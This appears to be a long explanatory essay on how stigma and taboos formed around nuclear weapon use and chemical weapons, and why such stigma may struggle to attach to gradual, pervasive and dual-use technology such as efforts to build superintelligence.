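# Why stigma attaches to rare, discrete acts and struggles with pervasive dual-use technology

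## What stigma is, and why discrete acts are said to attract it

Stigma is a mark of disgrace that others attach to an actor, a practice or an object, and it socially disadvantages whoever bears it. Sociologists have used the idea to study how people treat those with conditions such as mental illness or HIV. Scholars of international relations later borrowed it to explain why governments avoid using certain weapons even when those weapons might be useful. Their standard example is the nuclear bomb, which no state has used in war since August 1945 and whose use is now considered almost unthinkable.

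It is unclear whether a similar stigma could restrain attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. The usual reason for doubt is that using a nuclear weapon is a discrete act, with a beginning, an end and an identifiable actor, which observers can count. AI improves through many small steps, none of which stands out from the one before, and people throughout the economry rely on the results, so it is hard to say which act a taboo would condemn. This argument combines several claims, some of which have much better support than others.

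### Norms, taboos and stigma

A norm is a shared standard of what an actor ought or ought not to do. A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat violating it as close to unthinkable and do not weigh it case by case. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005), a political scientist's history of the nuclear taboo, defines the taboo as the belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons, rather than the fact that nobody does. This distinction matters for every later case. Hardly anyone commutes by penny-farthing, for example, though no norm forbids it. Conversely, political and military leaders began to speak of a nuclear taboo in the early 1950s, when a tradition of non-use hardly existed.

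So years without a detonation do not prove a taboo. Tannenwald looks instead at how people talk about the weapons, at the institutions and agreements that restrict them, and at changes in military policy. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, adds that the taboo may look robust because of survivorship bias, since we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. But this concern applies fully only to wars that would have left nobody to study them, because a limited strike would have left many witnesses.

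Stigma is a social penalty that can help enforce a norm. The sociologist Erving Goffman defined it as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", and Bruce Link and Jo Phelan later divided the process into parts: people label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and then take status and opportunities away from the labelled. This requires enough power over the people being labelled. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies this to states and argues that a label alone is not stigma. Her example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they appear. The ranking affects how much development aid a country gets, but she reserves the term "full stigmatization" for cases that involve loss of status and discrimination. Any campaign against a technology can therefore be tested by asking who lost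 standing, and with whom.

Most writers speak of stigmatizing nuclear weapons, not the states that own them. But as Sauer and Reveraert (2018) point out in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, the purpose is to change what the owners do, so the stigma has to reach them. It mostly has not, because the taboo covers using the weapons but not possessing them, and the nuclear-armed states treat their arsenals as a source of prestige. This contrast supports the idea that stigma attaches more readily to discrete acts, since the technology is the same in both cases. The evidence is limited, though, because the owners include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and if stigma depends on power, they would be hard to shame anyway.

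Tannenwald also calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm, a boundary so clear that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. One explanation is that such lines are focal points, options that parties settle on without agreement because each expects the others to find them obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons at all" is one. Tannenwald accepts part of this but denies that focal points are natural. The bomb carried no particular stigma in 1945. People first had to put it in a separate category from other explosives, as a UN commission did in 1948 when it defined "weapons of mass destruction", and then had to defend the category as engineers developed smaller nuclear weapons.

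### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the claim that stigma favours discrete acts has four premises:

1. Condemnation needs an event, something observers can notice and date.
2. It needs an author, an actor whom observers can hold to account.
3. It needs a reading of intent: observers must be able to tell that the author meant to do it.
4. It needs observers who classify the event alike.

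Stigma has a clear target when all four conditions hold. When few of them hold, the argument goes, condemnation either never forms or attaches to something other than what people feared.

The first three premises closely match what psychologists have found about ordinary blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, describe blame as a series of steps. People detect an event that departs from a norm, work out whether an agent caused it, and decide whether the agent did so on purpose. They then ask about the agent's reasons if it was on purpose, or whether the agent should and could have prevented the event if it wasn't. People don't blame anyone for a hurricane, for example, because no agent caused it. The model concerns blame in everyday social life. Malle and colleagues think it also helps explain blame of groups, but applying it to governments and companies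 is a stretch, though a plausible one.

An imagined act may be enough to attract stigma, provided everyone imagines the same one. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a research group's report on technologies that people had reason to pursue but did not, describes a hypothetical oil executive who pays to spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere to slow global warming and protect his business. It compares him to a Bond villain. The evidence here is one writer's intuition, not a measurement.

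Premise 4 has a different basis. Stigma requires a group, whereas one person can blame alone. Adler-Nissen argues that because states disagree about what counts as normal behaviour, an attempt to impose stigma can backfire and make the accusers look like the transgressors. In her account, Cuba responded to being stigmatised by stigmatising its accusers.

The premise about intent is the weakest of the four. The step model already allows blame without intent, based on what the agent should have prevented. The law can go further by not requiring proof of a guilty mind. In *Mental states*, a review of when intentions matter to moral judgment, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) note that legislators tend to drop this requirement where proof is hard to get or the activity is especially dangerous. In England, for example, a court can convict someone of drink-driving on a reading above the legal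 limit, without knowing what the driver intended. The reading is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the rule is meant to address. The rule can do without intent because the reading supplies both the event and its classification.

Intent matters to moral condemnation, even of taboo acts, though a well-designed rule can work without it. Early experiments suggested that people care less about intent when an act is disgusting than when it is merely harmful. But Kupfer and colleagues report that in newer experiments, where participants get the same information about intent in both conditions, it counts equally in both.

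Nuclear use meets all four premises. Nobody could miss a detonation over a city, few states could have ordered it, observers would probably read it as deliberate (an accidental or unauthorized launch being the exception), and everyone now agrees on what to call it. AI development meets them less well. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and experts are often wrong about what a system can do (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AI development also involves more actors. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. But the makers of those models are known, and a large AI model usually has a company's name on it, so AI development meets the second premise better than the first.

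### Three properties that the contrast runs together

"The bomb is discrete and AI is diffuse" sounds like one observation. It contains at least three.

Gradual change, pervasive use and dual-use each make it harder for stigma to attach, for different reasons. When change is gradual rather than discrete, there is no single event to condemn. When a technology is pervasive rather than rare, many people and firms use it and depend on it, so many people are responsible, and those who might condemn it are also customers. When a technology is dual-use rather than single-purpose, the same equipment or knowledge serves both accepted and condemned purposes. Observers can still see the event and who is responsible, but they have difficulty judging intent or agreeing on what happened.

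Suppose one neighbour moves a garden fence a metre onto the next plot in a single afternoon. Another, on a different street, moves his a few centimetres each time a post rots and gains the same metre over thirty years. Fences are equally common on both streets, and each fence encloses its owner's garden while taking land from the one next door, so the two cases differ only in pace. The first neighbour will have a row by the evening, but the second may never have one because no single move was big enough to argue over.

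Keeping the properties apart also shows that the usual comparison is unfair, because it compares one act involving nuclear weapons with AI as a whole technology. Nuclear technology as a whole is also dual-use, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. According to Klyman and Piliero, it helps that a power station can run without the steps needed only for bomb-making, which are enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium. AI has no such separation, since a system that helps chemists find drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. If that is right, whether a line holds for a dual-use technology depends on how easily an outsider can tell its uses apart. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use this factor, along with how widely a country has integrated the technology, to explain when arms control works.

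### What a bid for superintelligence is

A bid for superintelligence is a deliberate attempt by a state or company to build superintelligence, usually ahead of rivals. The phrase echoes *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which predicts that rival states will respond to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage. On that view, it is important to recognize a bid correctly. Yet the paper lists defining thresholds for escalation and signalling intent among the "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have ambiguous requirements.

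The difficulty starts with the definition, which identifies a bid for superintelligence by its aim. A detonation can be recognised without knowing what the pilot intended. But two companies could carry out identical training runs (the computation that produces an AI model), one to sell a better coding assistant and the other as a step towards superintelligence, and an inspector in the data centre could not tell them apart. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it happens in software. That seems too strong, since training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are physical objects in short supply. An outsider can see the chips but not the purpose they serve.

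Observers also disagree about when AI milestones have been reached. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who hold that artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. Observers who cannot agree on whether this milestone has been reached are unlikely to agree on who has reached the next one. Existing proposals have the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid parties even to "seek to develop" superintelligence, so identifying a violation would depend largely on judging intent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most thresholds proposed for AI lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

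But the aim is not always secret. In 2024 a US congressional commission openly recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. When an actor announces its intention, premises 2 and 3 are largely satisfied, but the event and a shared name for it are still missing. A separate obstacle is that few people in power want to condemn the race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that leading in AI brings prestige and that restraint looks like weakness. Nuclear arsenals suggest that a particular act can become taboo despite such prestige, though they also suggest that the taboo may leave much else untouched.

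### Seven cases, and the many left out

Past attempts at stigma can test these claims because they mix the three properties differently.

| Attempt at stigma | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | The most favourable conditions: a discrete, rare act with one purpose |
| Chemical weapons | Dual-use: a large legal industry handles related chemicals |
| Nuclear testing | Gradual against discrete: each test is a countable step within the long process of developing weapons |
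| Eugenics | Pervasive: the programme had supporters across science, medicine and government |
| Gain-of-function research, which gives organisms such as viruses new or enhanced abilities | Dual-use, where experts dispute which experiments belong in the category |
| Autonomous weapons | Gradual: autonomy comes in degrees |
| Coal and other fossil fuels | Pervasive and continuous, with little doubt about what a power station is for |

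These seven cases are not controlled experiments. They also differ in how much harm people feared, how useful the technology was and how powerful its owners were, and there are too few of them to separate these factors. Other candidates include cyber weapons, which are about as diffuse as weapons get. Mazanec and Shamai ask in *Stigmatizing cyber and information warfare* whether anyone could stigmatize them.

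In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of new technologies, surveys many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Some delays had nothing to do with danger. Weavers went without the flying shuttle until 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, and for centuries English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned them. Other cases look more like restraint. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust" radiological weapons, and Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built.

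Stigma probably explains rather little of this restraint. Maas finds a mix of motives, including cost, doubts about feasibility, bureaucratic infighting and political upheaval. Restraint seems to have come from real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases, and stigma could have played a part in only some of those. He also warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long period of development with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Small steps in AI are profitable, which is a further reason to worry about gradual processes.

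Maas argues that historians undercount restraint, because weapons that were never built get little attention while the failures of arms control are well remembered. With stigma, historians are more likely to overestimate how often campaigns succeed. A successful campaign leaves a treaty, a literature and often a word that people still use as an insult, while one that persuaded nobody leaves a few pamphlets at most. Any list of famous stigmas will therefore make stigma look easier to create than it is. The missing failures may well be concentrated among gradual and pervasive technologies, where campaigners had no single event to point to.

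## Nuclear use: how an all-or-none line holds

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for eighty-one years, although nuclear-armed states have fought long wars in that time and lost some. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the simplicity of the rule against nuclear use had a lot to do with this. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book.

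### Why "none" works better than "some"

Enemies at war can rarely negotiate limits on the fighting. Instead, each side shows through its conduct which limits it would accept, and watches whether the other side follows. Schelling calls this tacit bargaining, and its drawback is that it leaves little room for detailed terms. A limit has to be simple and conspicuous enough for the enemy to recognise it from behaviour alone. In the Korean War, for example, the United States did not bomb beyond the Yalu River, the border with China, and its opponents did not bomb South Korea or the American bases in Japan.

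Schelling applies this to poison gas, which the European powers held back in the Second World War. They could have followed many other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence. Schelling grants that some of these might have made sense and many might have been fairer to both sides. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint. "No gas" was a focal point because it was almost the only rule both sides could guess.

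The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, it's hard to see why eleven are not. A rule that allows them only against troops in the field leaves open how close to a village the troops may be, and one that allows them only in desperate situations leaves open how desperate. Once a commander has used one to destroy a bridge over the Yalu, a second target will be almost as tempting. Enemies are therefore unlikely to settle on an intermediate limit, and whoever reaches one will find it hard to stop there. A rule of "no nuclears" avoids both problems.

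Limits above zero can hold too. One of Schelling's examples is street gangs that fight with fists and stones but not with knives or guns, a limit that still allows plenty of violence. A limit seems to need a break that everyone notices, and zero is the easiest break to notice when a weapon otherwise comes in any number and size. Schelling's explanation for why people see a break between nuclear and conventional weapons is simply that "everybody knows the difference". The size of the explosion can't be the reason, since a small nuclear bomb may release no more energy than a single large raid with ordinary explosives.

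The belief that nuclear weapons are different from conventional ones can be self-fulfilling, even if the distinction has no basis in physics. If leaders on both sides expect a war to become far more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, they will hesitate to cause one. If one happens anyway, they will brace for rapid escalation, which makes escalation more likely.

Expectations also build on the past. Schelling thought that the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea set a fundamental precedent. He argued that a government wanting to be free to use them later would have had a strong case for using them there, even without any military need, to keep them ordinary. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom" against another for nineteen years, and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling commented that the nineteen years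 were part of the reason why. Each war that stays non-nuclear gives leaders more evidence of what other leaders expect, and makes the next use a sharper break with the past. The precedent grows much more when a nuclear power accepts a costly defeat without using the bomb than in a year when nobody had any reason to use it.

### How politics made the line

In 1945 not everybody recognized a difference between atomic and conventional bombing. Tannenwald reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The attacks seemed legitimate to most US leaders, and in many ways they continued an air war in which the norm against bombing cities had already worn away. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. The US Air Force planned to use atomic bombs in future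 wars in much the same way.

Poison gas offered a competing model for how people might see atomic weapons. The Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists in June 1945, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan and suggested that the public might come to reject atomic weapons as it had rejected gas. US officials worried about the same comparison once reports of radiation deaths began to arrive from Japan. Tannenwald thinks this worry led General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, to play down radiation sickness.

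President Truman did much to set the bomb apart from other weapons, though he also began an immense nuclear build-up. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombings, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces and reserved the decision to use them for the president. Chance also played a part. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" comes from language that the science administrator Vannevar Bush drafted in 1945, and Bush later recalled that he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

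The Soviet Union had a more self-interested reason for drawing the line. While it was building its own nuclear weapons, it regularly proposed banning their use, partly to discredit the American arsenal. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition to ban the bomb, which 500 million people signed. Starting in 1954, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests brought many more people into the movement, including scientists, church groups and housewives. By the mid-1950s, polls were starting to show that most Americans supported a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders considered one.

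The Eisenhower administration opposed the taboo on using nuclear weapons. From 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles campaigned against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons, and in October of that year he told the National Security Council that they must "somehow or other" remove the taboo. His argument was stronger because engineers had begun to produce small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Government policy treated these as available for use like other munitions, and in 1957 Dulles wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that using them need not cause vast destruction. He was in effect proposing "some nuclears", with the backing of the strongest military power in the world.

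The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready, and that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, others would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". A year later Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of US opinion opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. Both men thought the stigma undeserved, but they gave way because other people held the taboo and they expected their country to lose standing if they ignored it. That makes the episode unusually good evidence of stigma.

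Tannenwald offers this history as a reply to the idea that the line was a natural focal point, but she mostly explains how people came to recognise the line, while Schelling explains why it is stable once they do. The physics did help the campaigners, because a bomb either draws on a nuclear reaction or it doesn't. Making the weapons smaller therefore never produced one that was only partly nuclear.

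### What the taboo leaves alone

The stigma against using nuclear weapons grew in the same years as the arsenals. While Dulles was losing the argument about use, the US armed services were building tactical nuclear weapons into their plans. In December 1954 NATO officially adopted the first use of these weapons as its response to a Soviet conventional attack, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

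Tannenwald points out that the nuclear taboo is unusual because states may openly acquire nuclear weapons and prepare to use them. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from having nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs pending complete disarmament. A 2017 treaty bans possession, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Even using the weapons is not clearly illegal in every case, since the World Court found in 1996 that it was "generally" unlawful but could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake.

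One reason for the gap is that possession continues from day to day and modernization consists of small improvements, such as better guidance or a replacement submarine, so neither resembles a detonation over a city. Becoming a nuclear power is more of an event, and it attracts more condemnation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty even defines its five permitted owners as the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

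The other reason is political. From the 1960s, governments increasingly accepted that nuclear weapons were for deterrence, not use. This strengthened the taboo, but it also gave the arsenals a respectable purpose. The nuclear powers could accept a line against use without giving up any warheads, and they might have resisted a more demanding line much more strongly.

Stigma has occasionally attached to a new weapon when people thought it would blur the line. In the late 1970s the Carter administration shelved the neutron bomb, which kills mainly through radiation and does relatively little damage to buildings. Critics had feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons. Critics would find it harder to raise the same objection to a modest gain in accuracy.

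Nuclear threats lack the clear boundary that nuclear use has, because a threat can be anything from a vague hint to an ultimatum. Tannenwald wrote in 2005 that direct nuclear threats to deter conventional attacks had lost much of their legitimacy, but Russian leaders have made repeated nuclear threats since invading Ukraine in 2022. The taboo may even make threats more useful, because a threat to do something almost unthinkable gets attention.

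### What Americans would accept

Most of Tannenwald's evidence concerns governments and campaigners. Other political scientists have tested whether the public holds the taboo, using survey experiments in which groups read slightly different versions of a scenario. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) summarizes the reasoning, which is that belief in a taboo should not shift easily when the advantages and disadvantages of breaking it change. If support for a nuclear strike rises as the strike becomes more useful, people are weighing it like any other option.

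In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional strikes and varied how well each would work. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and willingness to use them depended largely on their military usefulness. Those who objected seemed to worry mainly that other states might follow the precedent against the United States or its allies, which is closer to Schelling's reasoning than to moral revulsion.

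In a second experiment, Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read about a hypothetical war that began when Iran attacked a US warship. The president could send troops to Tehran, in a ground war that would kill 20,000 Americans, or use a nuclear weapon against Iranian civilians (Stanford News, 2017). Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 percent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent still approved if it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

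Ordinary polls had suggested less support for nuclear use. Approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. But the experiment, unlike a poll about Hiroshima, made respondents weigh opposition to a nuclear strike against the deaths of American soldiers.

The newest replication, which also has the most detailed design, is *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* by Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026). In the autumn of 2024, they gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran scenario that varied how many Iranian civilians a strike would kill and how many US troops would die in the ground war. When the story gave no figure for troop deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When it projected 40,000 troop deaths, 50 percent did.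 Between the same two conditions, support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

Slovic and colleagues had said in advance that such a rise would count against a true taboo, and it shows that many people weigh nuclear use case by case. Yet about 70 percent of choices were for the ground war, and many who made that choice rejected nuclear weapons or the killing of civilians outright. The taboo seems real for some people but nearly absent in others. Among respondents with the most punitive attitudes, measured by questions on topics such as the death penalty, more than 40 percent would have killed 100,000 or even two million civilians to save 100 soldiers.

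Support looks lower than in 2015, since only half chose the bomb even with twice as many American lives at stake, but this may not reflect a change of opinion. Sagan's figures count people who approved of a strike, while the later survey made people choose between a strike and the ground war. The later survey's respondents were also paid online volunteers, with almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more broadly that the earlier experiments used fictitious scenarios, which lack real political stakes and context.

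A leader considering nuclear use would have to weigh how other countries would react. A US policy paper of 1950 predicted that foreigners would condemn American nuclear use more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) examined public support for nuclear use by foreign countries, and an account in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and support was no lower for an ally or partner than for their own government. This suggests that a leader might face less condemnation from friendly countries than Dulles feared. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to states that don't.

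### Whether prudence is enough

Some scholars doubt that the taboo explains much. They argue that leaders avoid using nuclear weapons because they fear retaliation or escalation, or because the weapons would not help them win, and that the moral language adds little. Tannenwald's main reply is that the strategic stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had already emerged. This timing supports her case but does not settle it. As Schelling observed, both sides already had nuclear weapons during the Korean War, and the Soviet Union had enough soldiers in reserve to threaten Europe, so American leaders had reasons for caution even then.

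Dulles's recorded private remarks are better evidence. He wanted to make nuclear weapons usable and named public opinion as an obstacle. One could still call his restraint prudent, since he was avoiding harm to his country, but his country faced that harm only because other people thought using the weapons was wrong. A taboo can therefore restrain a leader who doesn't believe in it, by giving him a prudent reason to respect it.

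The surveys also weaken a purely prudential account. None of the targets in the experiments in the United States and India had nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation by the target can't explain why so many respondents withheld support. In the 2024 survey, people who chose the ground war gave mixed reasons. Some thought it immoral to kill civilians, while others expected that the rest of the world would turn against the United States or that other countries would feel free to use their own nuclear weapons.

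As of 2026, the line has held, but the public's commitment to it looks conditional. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* concluded from the 2015 experiment that nobody should count on the American public to restrain a president. People do still seem to see nuclear weapons as a separate kind of thing, a perception that Tannenwald, in an interview with Washington Monthly, called the most important restraint.

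Low-yield weapons with precise guidance could weaken that sense, because they revive Dulles's argument that a small nuclear strike need not be a catastrophe. The 2024 survey offers a rough test of how persuasive that argument might be. After their first choice, respondents learned that the military had two possible targets, one where a strike would kill 100,000 civilians and another where it would kill two million. Among those who had at first seen only the deadlier strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. One of them described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had at first seen only the smaller strike, adding the deadlier one barely changed total support. Slovic and colleagues worry that advisers could influence a president in the same way, deliberately or not, by their choice of which options to present.

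## Chemical weapons: condemning a purpose inside a legal industry

Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a nuclear explosion, so a rule against nuclear use barely affects industry. Chemical weapons look like a harder case, because some of them are ordinary industrial goods. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and manufacturers use it to make plastics and medicines. Chlorine was also the first gas of modern chemical warfare. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), dates its first use to 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes near the Belgian town of Ypres. World output is now more than 55 million tonnes a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on The Trench, the site of the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. At that rate, the world produces the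 amount released at Ypres about every minute and a half.

Using a chemical as a weapon can carry stigma even when the chemical also has legal uses. The Syrian government repeatedly attacked towns with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, in the 2010s, but consistently denied it.

### How the taboo formed

The political scientist Richard Price argues that the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to luck. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald trace the taboo to an 1899 conference in The Hague, where governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. The delegates agreed largely because they didn't think the ban mattered much. The ban failed to prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but it gave later diplomats a rule to reaffirm, and Price thinks they would probably not have agreed to a new one.

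After the war, chemical manufacturers in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the military's gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated these frightening claims, and the campaign backfired by creating pressure for a ban. The fear was out of proportion to the danger, since troops could defend themselves against gas better than against other new weapons.

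At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of gases with large peacetime uses, and recommended only a ban on gassing cities. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a general ban on use anyway. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but diplomats reused its wording in Geneva three years later.

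The taboo's growth is visible in how governments talked about gas. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas use as no crueller than artillery. During the US Senate's debate on the Geneva treaty, Senator David Reed argued that blinding enemies for an hour was kinder than blowing them up. But when Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, it admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and then claimed self-defence while endorsing the general rule against chemical weapons. In BackStory's radio programme *Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that such denials strengthened the taboo because even the users treated gas as abnormal.

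It is less clear how much restraint the taboo explains. The obvious rival explanation is that the European powers refrained from gas warfare in the Second World War because they feared retaliation. Price and Tannenwald reply that the United States did not gas Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, although by their account gas would have been very effective there and the United States faced no threat of retaliation in kind. If they are right about the threat, this is a strong example of the taboo restraining a state. But Spain used gas against Berber rebels in Morocco in the 1920s, and Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, when neither had much retaliation to fear. Price attributes this pattern to a belief that the rule protected only "civilized" nations. Italy did say that Ethiopia was unworthy of that status, but an attacker who simply feared retaliation would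 have chosen the same victims.

### Why the 1925 ban covered only use

At a 1925 conference in Geneva on regulating the arms trade, the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed also banning exports of poison gas intended for war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that Burton acknowledged two difficulties with his proposal. Someone would have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and countries without a chemical industry would lose their only source of such weapons while producers kept theirs.

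The committee that examined the proposal received discouraging scientific advice on the first difficulty. André Mayer of the Collège de France reported that making injurious gases differed very little from making medicines. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University warned that a country could convert its chemical factories to war production "almost overnight". The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes this as the moment when diplomats discovered the dual-use dilemma. The second difficulty, just as serious, was that no small country would willingly give up its supply as long as gas warfare remained legal.

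So the delegates banned use instead. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. They chose this because they could forbid use without interfering with trade, and because the other restrictions made little sense until use was banned. Use is also the most visible part of chemical warfare, but this does not seem to have been their main reason.

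The Protocol still allowed governments to develop, make and stockpile chemical weapons, and it provided for no inspections. The promise not to use them applied only between countries that had joined, and many reserved the right to retaliate. According to Zanders, the share of independent states with an offensive chemical weapons programme peaked on the eve of the Second World War. As with nuclear weapons, the norm against use held in Europe while governments continued to prepare for it.

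### Deciding when chlorine is a weapon

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned development, production and stockpiling. Its negotiators therefore had to solve the problem that the delegates of 1925 had failed to solve. They adopted the general purpose criterion, which defines a chemical weapon by its intended use.

Under the Convention, any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes is a toxic chemical. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon, as does every precursor used to make one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. There are four permitted purposes:

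- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military activities that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

Because the ban is the default, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, guide inspections and do not define what a weapon is. Chlorine is not on any of them because the negotiators did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and because the industry handles far too much of it to inspect.

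A water plant can legally keep a shed full of chlorine cylinders, even though they could kill many people, because chlorine is suitable for disinfecting water and the number of cylinders roughly matches the amount of water the plant treats. A stock of the nerve agent sarin would fail the test of type, because no water plant needs it. A fifty-year supply of chlorine would raise questions about quantity.

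Suppose an air force takes one cylinder from the shed to drop on a town. The cylinder legally becomes a chemical weapon as soon as the air force intends to use it that way. But its type is unchanged and one missing cylinder is easy to overlook, so evidence of type and quantity won't reveal the diversion. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of it until somebody modifies the cylinder or drops it.

In January, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026), which oversees the Convention, published a detailed study of a cylinder that the Syrian air force dropped on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. It landed about 300 metres from a hospital and released chlorine that injured at least 35 people. Somebody had strapped it into a steel cradle with three fins, making it similar to a barrel bomb, an improvised munition that crews push out of helicopters. The valve's protective cap was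 missing, which would help the gas escape on impact, and the investigators counted this as a sign of intent. The cylinder was an ordinary commercial one made in 2001. In March, the OPCW (2026) added a note to its report explaining that such cylinders have many uses and that the markings did not indicate where this one came from or what it held.

### Naming the user in Syria

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, caused an outcry that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not, as Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line*. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Convention and agreed to surrender its chemical weapons, and the strikes did not take place. Price argued soon afterwards that the episode had strengthened the taboo, partly because both sides in the war denied using gas.

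But chlorine attacks followed within months. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for at least three of them, in 2014 and 2015. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal, and in 2018 the OPCW's member states set up a new team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team has published five reports.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Forces blamed |
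|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The Douma attack killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The investigating team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe something, and it leaves decisions about guilt to others.

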